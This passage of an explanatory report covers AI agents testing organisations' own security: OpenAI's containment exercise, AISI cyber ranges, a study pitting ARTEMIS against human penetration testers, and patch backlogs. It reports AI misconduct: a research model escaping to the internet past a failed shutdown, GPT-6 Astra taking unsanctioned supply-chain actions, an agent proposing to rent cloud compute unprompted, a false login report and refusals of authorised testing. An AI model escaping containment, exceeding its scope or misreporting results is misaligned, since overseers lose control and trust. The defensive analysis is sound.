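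It is less clear whether the exercise justified resuming training. Finding and fixing flaws shows that the isolation has improved. To show that it is good enough, OpenAI would want a final round after the repairs in which equally capable agents tried equally hard and failed to breach it. Neither BNN Bloomberg nor DIGIT reports such a round. Its result would also be out of date once the next model arrived, which is a good argument for continuous testing. By November, OpenAI's strongest models were testing the containment continually, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

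Trying to break out also doesn't test everything that went wrong in September. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. Agents could look for a way out for weeks without revealing that fault, unless the exercise also covered the response to alerts. OpenAI added monitoring afterwards.

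According to the published accounts, OpenAI both set the condition for resuming and judged that it had met it. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, reviewed a related system, separately from the test of the training systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes. Their review suggests that outsiders can find vulnerabilities a developer has missed, even when the developer has very capable models and every reason to look.

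The scale would also be hard for others to copy. At an assumed average price of £1.50 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost £450,000, more than 450 times AISI's whole token bill. OpenAI's cost is probably lower because it runs the models on its own computers, though it can't use those computers for training while they run these tests.

### Google and Anthropic

Google makes similar claims with much less detail. *Vulnerability management with AI*, a Google Cloud guide for customers, says Google uses AI to find and repair vulnerabilities in its own infrastructure. *Protect codebases at machine speed*, a Google Cloud product page, says Google has also tested CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that finds and repairs flaws in code, across its own production environments. Neither claim comes with a count or an error rate.

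The figures Google does give are for other people's software. Researchers at Mandiant, its security subsidiary, built a sequence of agents that found dozens of flaws in widely used web extensions and open-source projects. Twelve had received public identifiers when Help Net Security published *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. A person reviews the first agent's threat model before the other agents start, at a point where a mistake about scope would affect everything that follows.

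OpenAI's playbook includes examples from two companies that don't train frontier models. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, applied agents to 128 code repositories. Ramp, a financial technology company, fixed about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the patches that agents wrote. Ramp's figure is a total over a stated period, which OpenAI doesn't give for itself. But there is no comparison with the previous six days, and OpenAI chose the figure for a deck that promotes the method.

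Anthropic has made the strongest claim about its own systems but given the least detail. When it launched Claude Code Security, a product that looks for vulnerabilities in customers' code, Anthropic wrote that it also used Claude to review its own code and had found it "extremely effective at securing Anthropic's systems". The figure it gave alongside that claim, more than 500 vulnerabilities that its team had found with Claude Opus 4.6, was for open-source software.

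A much larger total followed from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to secure important software. CyberScoop's *Anthropic: Mythos finds more than 10,000 software flaws in first month* reports that the project uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws in that time, and that several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The gap between finding flaws and fixing them also widened, which is the same bottleneck that OpenAI described.

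These results make it quite likely that Claude finds real faults in Anthropic's code as well. They are weaker evidence about the rest of Anthropic's systems. A company's security also depends on permissions, settings and purchased software, and the worst published weakness at AISI was a misconfiguration.

Cathedral's intrusion is a small outside test of whether Claude's reviews made Anthropic's own software more secure. According to Anthropic, Cathedral's agents failed against that software before they got in through commercial tools. One startup's failure over a few days is weak evidence that the reviews made the difference. But it is consistent with the idea that the reviews protected the code they covered and left Anthropic exposed through other companies' software.

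## How do AI agents compare with human penetration testers?

AISI and OpenAI both used agents to find real weaknesses, but neither gave people the same task for the same number of hours. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. In the Stanford-led study, ten security professionals and several AI agents attacked the same live network under the same scoring rules. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second.

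### Ten professionals and one university network

The target was a large research university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. All participants started with a student's account, similar to the ordinary researcher's access that AISI gave its imagined intruder. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only what it found in the first ten.

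ARTEMIS is a scaffold, software that organises a model's work. A supervisor model hands tasks to sub-agents, up to eight at a time in this test. A separate module checks that a suspected weakness is relevant and reproducible before ARTEMIS reports it. One version of ARTEMIS ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5. In the other, several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared the supervisor role, and the sub-agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

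The researchers also tried six existing agents. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still surveying the network. Codex found some weaknesses but stopped in under 20 minutes. CyAgent, which the researchers ran with two models, lasted just under two hours.

Each weakness earned points for severity, from one for a minor observation to eight for a critical flaw, and for technical difficulty. For difficulty, a tester who exploited a weakness got the sum of two scores, one for how hard it was to detect and one for how hard it was to exploit. A tester who only confirmed the weakness got the detection score minus a fifth of the exploitation score. For example, a weakness that scored four for detection and five for exploitation (invented numbers) would earn nine difficulty points if exploited and three if only confirmed.

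| Place | Tester | Reports | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

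Ordinary penetration tests give more weight to vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, so rewarding difficulty was an unusual choice. It hardly affects the result, though, since ARTEMIS with mixed models still comes second when scored on severity alone, and comes third on difficulty alone.

ARTEMIS's second place is still a fragile result. It averaged between ten and eleven points per valid finding, so with one fewer finding it would have come fourth. The researchers ran each version once and say their samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests. The winner had studied the network from outside before the timed test began. The scores do support the conclusions that a good scaffold with mid-2025 models performed like a strong professional over ten hours, and that the scaffold mattered a great deal. GPT-5 beat half the professionals when run in ARTEMIS but came last when run in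 CyAgent.

The scoring formula does not deduct points for false positives, which favours the agents. The ten professionals submitted 71 reports, of which 69 were valid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which 15 were valid, despite a module meant to filter out invalid ones. OpenAI later reported a far lower false-positive rate of 0.81%, but it counted only findings it had already reproduced in a running copy.

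### Is the agent really cheaper?

The ARTEMIS version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 an hour for a professional. The study's summary compares the professional's rate with $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", but the $18 version came seventh.

The $60 is also only the average American penetration tester's salary divided by working hours. An employer pays overheads as well, and a consultancy charges even more. The researchers paid their professionals $200 an hour, if each worked exactly the ten hours requested.

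False positives further reduce the agents' price advantage. The table below assumes that each tester works for ten hours, that people cost $60 an hour, and that an engineer takes an hour and a half to check each report. The checking time is the same guess as in the AISI example.

| Tester | Cost per valid finding | Cost including checks |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $30 | $195 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | $66 | $176 |
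| Average of the ten professionals | $87 | $180 |

The three cost about the same once the cost of checking their reports is included. The assumptions could overstate or understate the cost of a professional. Engineers would probably check a professional's reports faster, knowing that nearly all of them are right, but few organisations can hire a penetration tester for the salary alone.

The table also leaves out the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while someone in the university's IT department watched the network. Paying one person $60 an hour to watch for ten hours would cost $600, slightly more than the model usage of the more expensive version. The saving therefore depends largely on how willing an organisation is to let the agent run unsupervised, and one that holds model weights should be less willing than most.

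### What the people found and the agent missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave them control of Windows machines through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, struggled with the interface, reported some minor faults in the same product and moved on. It also claimed to have logged in to a system when the site had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would not make.

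Working in text helped ARTEMIS on another target, an old server with encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not load its page. The professionals gave up on the server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

ARTEMIS's main difficulty seems to have been working out where to look. The researchers picked four weaknesses that human testers had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each weakness with at least one level of hint. This is encouraging for organisations that test themselves, because they can give an agent much better hints than an outsider could, such as source code, design documents and a list of the parts their engineers worry about.

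Each professional also missed most of the 49 distinct weaknesses that the group found. The most that any of them found was 13, and the average was seven. Two of the weaknesses appeared in most of the professionals' reports, but most of the others appeared in only one or two. An organisation that hires one good tester for ten hours should therefore expect to miss many weaknesses, and adding an agent that misses different ones can be worthwhile even if it is no better than the tester. Ten hours is short, though, since most penetration tests last a week or two.

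### Newer models

The models in ARTEMIS are well over a year old. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this more recent model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real products that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less than Sol's, assuming the same price per token. These tests didn't include human testers, but the results make it likely that ARTEMIS would place higher today with a current model, or at least report fewer of the shallow findings a conventional scanner could have produced.

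Refusals remain a problem. Claude Code refused to take part in the university test, although ARTEMIS ran on some of the same models without any refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates in August 2026. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for defenders it had vetted.

Newer models may also need closer monitoring. No agent left the agreed scope in the university study, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

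### Mythos and the classified systems

In an exercise that became public in June 2026, American intelligence agencies ran Anthropic's Mythos against their own classified systems. Of all the published cases, this one has the target most like a developer's vault, but also the least detail. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) explains how the two circulating accounts of the result differ.

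The first and stronger account came from Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, at a hearing on 11 June. Warner said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks.

An unnamed US official later made a narrower claim to the Associated Press, saying that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive classified systems within hours. The official did not say that Mythos had exploited them in that time. Nobody has claimed that the exercise compromised a real system from outside.

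It is hard to choose between the two accounts. Rudd was in a position to know, but the public has his words only through Warner, who was arguing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. "Found a way in" can easily become "broke in" when someone summarises a technical briefing. The official spoke more carefully, but anonymously and very briefly. Anthropic has not disclosed what the test found.

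The narrower version is safer to rely on and still significant. These agencies presumably guard their classified systems at least as carefully as a developer guards its weights, and a model found weaknesses there quickly. But this is almost no evidence of how Mythos compares with people. The "weeks" in Warner's account may be the time a human team would need, but neither account mentions a human team that tried the same systems, what access Mythos started with, or how many of its findings were real. The NSA has permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks, which suggests someone there found it useful.

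### Companies' own tests

Sophos, a company that sells security products and services, gave the AI agent OpenClaw a set of penetration-testing tools and had it test one of the company's own older networks. The agent produced 23 findings across 11 possible routes of attack, according to Sophos's summary, published by SecuritySenses as *We Gave OpenClaw Red Team Tools (It Found Domain Admin)* (2026). It took three hours to do work that takes the company's human team three days.

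This evidence comes from a security vendor, which has an interest in reporting a dramatic result. An old network is also fairly easy to break into. The comparison is with the team's usual pace, so it doesn't show that the agent found everything the team would have found in three days.

When the agent got stuck, it proposed renting a powerful cloud computer to get past the obstacle, which nobody had suggested. That should interest a cautious owner, because a human tester who had the same idea would also have known whether the contract covered it. Sophos had put guardrails around the agent, and still warns others to expect refusals from the model.

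Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes an older example. In summer 2025 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. It estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. Anthropic has an interest in this result too, and the task was to reproduce attacks, which is easier than finding an unknown weakness. But fast reproduction lets a team repair something and run the same attack again that afternoon, whereas few organisations would pay a human team to come back after every repair.

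### The simulated networks

The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Its 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The model later completed the range in six of ten attempts and a simulated industrial control system in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

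*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that by the summer four publicly released models had already solved The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved it only once in ten attempts and completed an average of 17 of the range's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

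AISI intended its next range, Zero Energy, to last longer. It simulates the IT network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it is the closest of these ranges to an AI developer's office. In The Last Ones, AISI had planted a way in for the models to find, but the new range had stronger controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design.

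GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That is about $11 an hour, which is less than the cheaper version of ARTEMIS costs. A typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

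AISI says both models formed hypotheses and built their own tools, doing original security research that it had not seen in its ranges before. On Zero Energy, the models had to work out for themselves where to look, the skill ARTEMIS had been weakest at.

Some coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took a little over five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to build one. A fair comparison would have human testers attempt Zero Energy with the same starting access as the model.

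A misconfiguration let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, though without a login. AISI plans to test both starting points separately in the next version. The network had this error even though experts had designed it to be secure and a national agency had reviewed it, which is a good reason to test systems as built.

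### Why a live network is different

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching and responding. In The Last Ones, a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a defended network, an agent that sets off alarms may lose its access in the first hour, and staff have a long time to notice an attack that takes 15 hours to succeed. The simulations therefore don't show whether a model could stay hidden or keep its access once somebody started looking for it.

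The university network was live, but it wasn't defended as it normally would be either. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. They did this for both people and agents, so it doesn't obviously bias the ranking, but it means that none of these comparisons shows whether people or agents are better at avoiding a security team.

Mistakes also matter more on a live network, where heavy scanning can slow or stop a service that people depend on and a careless test can destroy data. If an agent breaks something in a simulation, the researchers can start again.

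But real networks are easier to attack in some ways. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no real users, so it offers fewer mistakes to exploit. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Attacking an ordinary company may therefore take less skill than solving Zero Energy.

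### What carries over to a developer or an evaluator

The university network is a reasonable stand-in for an evaluator's because both have many researchers with ordinary accounts, a mixture of old and new machines, and software installed for one project and then forgotten. If agents can work through thousands of such machines and follow several leads at once, they can probably do the same at an institute. One professional in the study noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. A supervisor that hands every lead to a sub-agent is less likely to leave one unexplored.

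The largest gap in these comparisons is cloud systems, where developers and evaluators keep much of their most sensitive work. Zero Energy had no cloud systems, and the university study put outside cloud providers off limits. AISI's test of its own cloud platform provides better evidence on cloud security.

An agent like ARTEMIS might be unable to use an internal dashboard built for people to click through, but the dashboard's owner can supply its code or build a text interface for the agent. Conventional scanners mostly look for published faults, so they are little help with a tool that exists in only one company. The weaker agents in the university study also mostly reported published faults and would probably have done badly on such a tool.

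Testing unusual research software requires the kind of work that GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy and in the real products that Irregular tested. OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown flaws in the isolation around the company's training systems. These results give an organisation with unusual software more reason to try an agent than ARTEMIS alone would have. But the agent still has to learn what the software is for. A shared folder of test results may be a leak or may be what the system is meant to provide, and a human tester can ask staff which it is.

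Almost none of this evidence covers attacks that rely on deceiving staff. The university study banned phishing, and Zero Energy had no staff to deceive. A human penetration tester can call the help desk and ask for a new password, if the contract allows it. An organisation that replaced its human testers with agents because of these results would not be measuring how its staff respond to such calls.

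## Does testing yourself first put defenders ahead of attackers?

The usual case for self-testing is about time. OpenAI calls the period in which defenders have better models than attackers the "defender's window". In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers will soon have models about as good at hacking as today's best.
2. Defenders can use today's best models now.
3. Defenders can also show those models their own source code, which outsiders can't see.
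4. So defenders can find their weaknesses first and close them before anyone uses them.

The last step also assumes that organisations fix the flaws they find before attackers catch up. The evidence for this assumption is weaker than for any other part of the argument.

### How long the head start lasts

OpenAI measures the window against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove these models' safeguards, and developers can't recall them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on cyber ranges. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months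 behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) reached a similar figure for its successor, GLM-5.3.

The newest estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), which reports that Moonshot AI's latest model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges, though neither completed AISI's hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the gap was about five months. AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in the spring, but one now appears to have done so.

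Estimates based on general ability suggest that defenders have less time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The hacking estimates are more relevant here, but 93 days is a sensible pessimistic figure for planning.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. According to AISI, a full-length attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

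These lags are measured from one model's release to another's, but few defenders start on release day. An AI developer can start before release because it already has the model. An ordinary company may spend two months deciding whether to give a model access to its code, which would leave it three of the five months.

### Attackers who don't have to wait

An attacker can also pay to use a closed model. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable at hacking than closed models already on public sale, such as Claude Opus 4.8, so the strongest model available to outsiders at the time was a closed one.

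A developer that keeps control of its model can hinder attackers by watching for misuse, blocking requests and banning customers, but these safeguards also slow down honest defenders. Anthropic found that its public models could build working attacks from published security fixes when it turned the safeguards off, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. How long defenders stay ahead of attackers who rent access to a model therefore depends on how well the safeguards hold, which can't be judged from release dates.

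Governments may not need to rent or download a model. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, China's 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't measure whether such private systems are behind, or by how much. This matters more to an AI developer than to most companies, because foreign states are among the most likely to steal model weights.

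The window also doesn't protect a developer from the model it is training. OpenAI's research model reached the internet on its own in September, which didn't depend on the lag before open-weight models catch up. Testing can still help against this risk, but the developer has to do it with an older, probably weaker model before the new one is running.

### What the source code adds

Access to source code used to be a large advantage, because few people had the skill to work out how a program behaves from the finished product alone. That advantage is now smaller, at least for software that attackers can get a copy of. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, whose source code is public, and the model built working attacks for eight (44%). It also built working attacks for eight of 21 fixes (38%) for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

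The comparison is imperfect because both the programs and the attacks differed. In both cases the model also started with a fix, which greatly narrows the search, so the result is better evidence of the model's ability to exploit a flaw than of its ability to find one.

Developers and evaluators have a stronger advantage over attackers when they test their own internal tools. Anyone can buy Windows and take it apart, but outsiders don't have a copy of the software that schedules a company's training runs. The owner can give an agent the code and the design documents. Hints of this kind helped ARTEMIS, though AISI got many poor reports from reading code alone.

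Organisations that work in the open lose some of this advantage. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre acknowledges that attackers can exploit the visibility of public code. AISI publishes its Inspect toolkit and a guide to its platform, so attackers can use a model to analyse them. There are good reasons to publish them, but AISI should probably test them first.

A defender who sees more than the attacker may still miss weaknesses the attacker will find. The human testers in the university study mostly found different weaknesses from one another, and AISI noticed that its models had different strengths. An attacker using a weaker model might therefore find something that a stronger one overlooked.

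When two models find the same flaw, the defender has less time to fix it than security researchers usually assume. Researchers traditionally give a software maker up to 90 days to prepare a fix before they publish. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that this practice rests on outdated assumptions, including that the finder is probably the only person who has spotted the flaw. If Anand is right, defenders should assume that an attacker may already know about any flaw they find.

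### The "10 questions"

In May 2026, Britain's NCSC published *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities*, guidance for organisations that feel pressure to try the new models. It addresses the step from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, and mostly warns against starting too soon. AISI refers readers of its own case study to this guidance.

According to Digital Watch, the guidance begins with what the organisation is trying to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it. The NCSC thinks that, for most organisations, installing known fixes and keeping out unauthorised users matter more than hunting for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists.

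The NCSC's figures support this. Of the roughly 400 vulnerabilities added to the US list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, only about 40 were zero-days when attackers first used them. In the other nine-tenths of cases, defenders had at least some chance to act first. But the list covers published software, so it can't include a misconfiguration like AISI's, which existed only on AISI's platform. An organisation with many homemade tools therefore has more reason to look for its own flaws than these figures suggest.

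The guidance then turns to the test itself. It asks organisations to think about:

- what information could leak, how long the model's provider keeps it, and which country's laws apply where the model runs
- whether the model can reach live systems, what permissions it has, and how well its sandbox contains it
- whether the test is legal
- who will check the results, which the NCSC says should involve both AI and people

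The NCSC also advises organisations to know how they will patch everything they build or use, which requires a list of their systems and the outside software those systems depend on. It recommends spending on people as well as tools, because it thinks models speed up skilled staff but do not replace them.

### Fixes that arrive late, or break things

OpenAI found that engineers had merged some patches into its code without deploying them everywhere. Recent work on open-weight models makes this look more serious. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

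Attackers can find a flaw in public code by reading its fix. They can't do this with OpenAI's private patches unless someone steals the code. But developers and evaluators run a lot of open-source software, including the tools that isolate their agents. The fix for the flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Brotli was public for months before users could install a version that included it.

The obvious remedy is to install fixes faster, but doing so can cause outages, as it did in November 2026. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press on failures within a week at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. AI had recently helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Jay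 Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA.

The NSA outage is the only one with such a direct statement, though the agency itself spoke of scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun deploying in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. The government said it had no evidence that the outages were linked. Hurried patching therefore explains one outage fairly well, but it is unclear whether it explains the others.

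The pressure to hurry is well documented, though. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, said emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

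A broken patch could lose an AI developer business, and it could also create a new security problem by stopping a monitoring service or weakening a sandbox. OpenAI has had to roll back few of its fixes, but a developer in a hurry is likely to cut the testing that prevents such accidents.

### A backlog in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an institute's agents confirm 12 weaknesses a week and its engineers can fix 8. The list of open weaknesses then grows by 4 a week. If the engineers fix weaknesses in the order they were confirmed, the wait in weeks for a new one to be fixed is roughly the length of the list divided by 8.

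| Weeks since testing began | Open weaknesses | Wait before a new finding is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2 weeks |
| 13 | 52 | 6.5 weeks |
| 26 | 104 | 13 weeks |
| 44 | 176 | 22 weeks |

After half a year, a weakness waits in the institute's queue for about as long as Raschka's 93 days. After 44 weeks, it waits five months, which is the gap between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. From then on, an attacker with an open-weight model could find a weakness while it was still in the queue, in which case the institute would have gained nothing by finding it first.

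Hiring late doesn't help much. If the institute raises its capacity to 13 fixes a week in week 26, the list shrinks by only one a week and takes two years to clear. It would be much better to hire the extra engineer before the agents start.

The institute could fix the serious weaknesses first. If three of the 12 are serious, its engineers can fix those within the week and spend the rest of their time on minor ones. The list still grows by four a week, but everything on it is minor. This is the right policy, but it would work well only if weaknesses were independent, and AISI's five-step attack shows that they can be combined. A list of 104 minor weaknesses contains 5,356 pairs, and a list twice as long contains 21,528. Nearly all the pairs will be harmless, but checking them with a model takes little compute.

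The longer the list grows, the more an intruder would gain by stealing it.

The institute should still look for weaknesses. They exist whether or not anyone records them, and an organisation that knows about one can restrict access, watch the system more closely or switch it off until a fix is ready. The institute should test in batches that its engineers can handle, starting with the systems that protect the weights or the answer keys.

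The example also assumes that findings arrive at a steady rate, which is probably too pessimistic for any single model, because the first thorough search of old code removes many of its faults. But a stronger model can find more, as GPT-6 Astra did in products that GPT-5.6 Sol had already examined. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the current rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

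Small teams already have backlogs of security reports. Rclone, a free program for copying files to and from cloud storage, received about 20 reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month, according to its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood (quoted in Willison, 2026). About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. AI tools helped sort the reports and draft fixes, but the work still took a huge amount of time.

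### Developers, institutes and everyone else

Developers benefit most from the window because they have the strongest models first and can move hundreds of people onto repairs. The argument is also strongest for their internal tools, which no attacker can study from outside and no supplier will patch for them. However, their most dangerous opponents may not be using open-weight models at all.

Evaluators have better access to strong models than one might expect. AISI and CAISI test models before release, but they need the developer's agreement to use those models on their own systems. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*, so some organisations outside the AI companies have also had an early start.

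Evaluators lack engineers. Even at AISI, the senior engineers who checked the reports presumably also had to design the repairs. A small nonprofit may have two or three such people. Eight fixes a week, as in the example, would be optimistic for them, and a thorough search by a strong model could find enough flaws in two weeks to take them a year to fix.

Such an institute can shorten the list without repairing everything on it by deleting old results, returning confidential material to developers when a project ends, and shutting down services that nobody uses. The Record reported that the NCSC gave similar advice when it warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", saying that some old technology may no longer be worth keeping if its owners can't secure it. Much of a research platform consists of finished experiments, so an institute can follow this advice more easily than a bank,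 which can't easily close the system that moves its customers' money.

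## What does the model see, and who else can learn it?

The more an institute deletes, the less a testing agent can come across. Everything the agent reads goes to the model. Outside customers normally use a closed frontier model on its provider's servers, so the text leaves their organisation. The model doesn't learn from the text, because using a model doesn't change its weights. But the provider may keep a copy, and there are further copies in the agent's notes and the organisation's own list of findings.

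### What the agent reads

A thorough test gives the model detailed information about the company. OpenAI's agents start from source code, cloud records and the company's security policy. OpenAI also gives them ownership records, the issue tracker and staff messages so that they can work out which team should fix a flaw. Help Net Security reported that the agents look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems, which they could hardly find without seeing who has access to what. Together, this information shows how the company's systems and teams are connected. An intruder would otherwise have to work that out from inside, at the risk of setting off an alarm.

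Credentials can get into the text too. AISI made stealing them one of its agent's goals. When an agent reads a file that contains a password, the password goes to the model. The owner can deal with this fairly easily by replacing every credential the agent could have reached.

No published self-test describes a model reading unpublished tests or another organisation's confidential files, and AISI's staging copy held no real data. But an evaluator's tests are partly software, so the questions or the grading code may be in the same repositories that a security reviewer would want to search.

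These materials stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A description of a weakness is of little use to a thief once engineers have fixed the weakness, but an answer key is worth stealing for as long as the evaluator uses the test. If a provider deletes its copy after a month, it therefore removes most of the danger from an answer key but very little from a weakness that was fixed within a week.

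### What providers promise to keep

OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store a customer's text after the model has answered. The table lists their terms for organisations in November 2026, taken from OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention | Up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse | None by default, but 30 days for the most capable models |
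| Zero retention | With OpenAI's approval | On request, but for the most capable models only if Anthropic expressly authorises it |
| Main exceptions | Legal duties; OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice | Legal duties; Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, even under zero retention |
| Training on the text | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission |

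The models with the strictest retention rules are the ones a tester would most want. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists every version of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 up to 5.2. Anthropic wants to retain text for 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. It lets some customers use the Fable models without retention for a limited time, but its offer doesn't mention Mythos. By default, none of its staff can read the stored text, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

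The filters presumably flag most customers' text only rarely. Security testing requires attack commands, so an organisation testing its own defences should assume that the filters will flag some of its most sensitive text. Neither company publishes how often this happens in authorised tests.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) tells customers that OpenAI staff can't review their content under zero retention, but the company's developer documentation describes an exception. If OpenAI thinks it necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can move a customer off zero retention for certain models, keep the text that its filters flag, and have people read it. It notifies the customer in advance, so an institute could stop testing before the change. Approval to use OpenAI's security models doesn't include zero retention, which customers have to request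 separately.

Both companies are now trying to detect misuse without holding the text. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across requests that the customer stores, and shows OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of an alert. Customers that want zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber have to set up this system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026, in which the records stay in the customer's cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff. Both designs are real improvements, but OpenAI's still reveals a little, since a run of severe alerts from a known institute would suggest that its agents were making progress, though not where.

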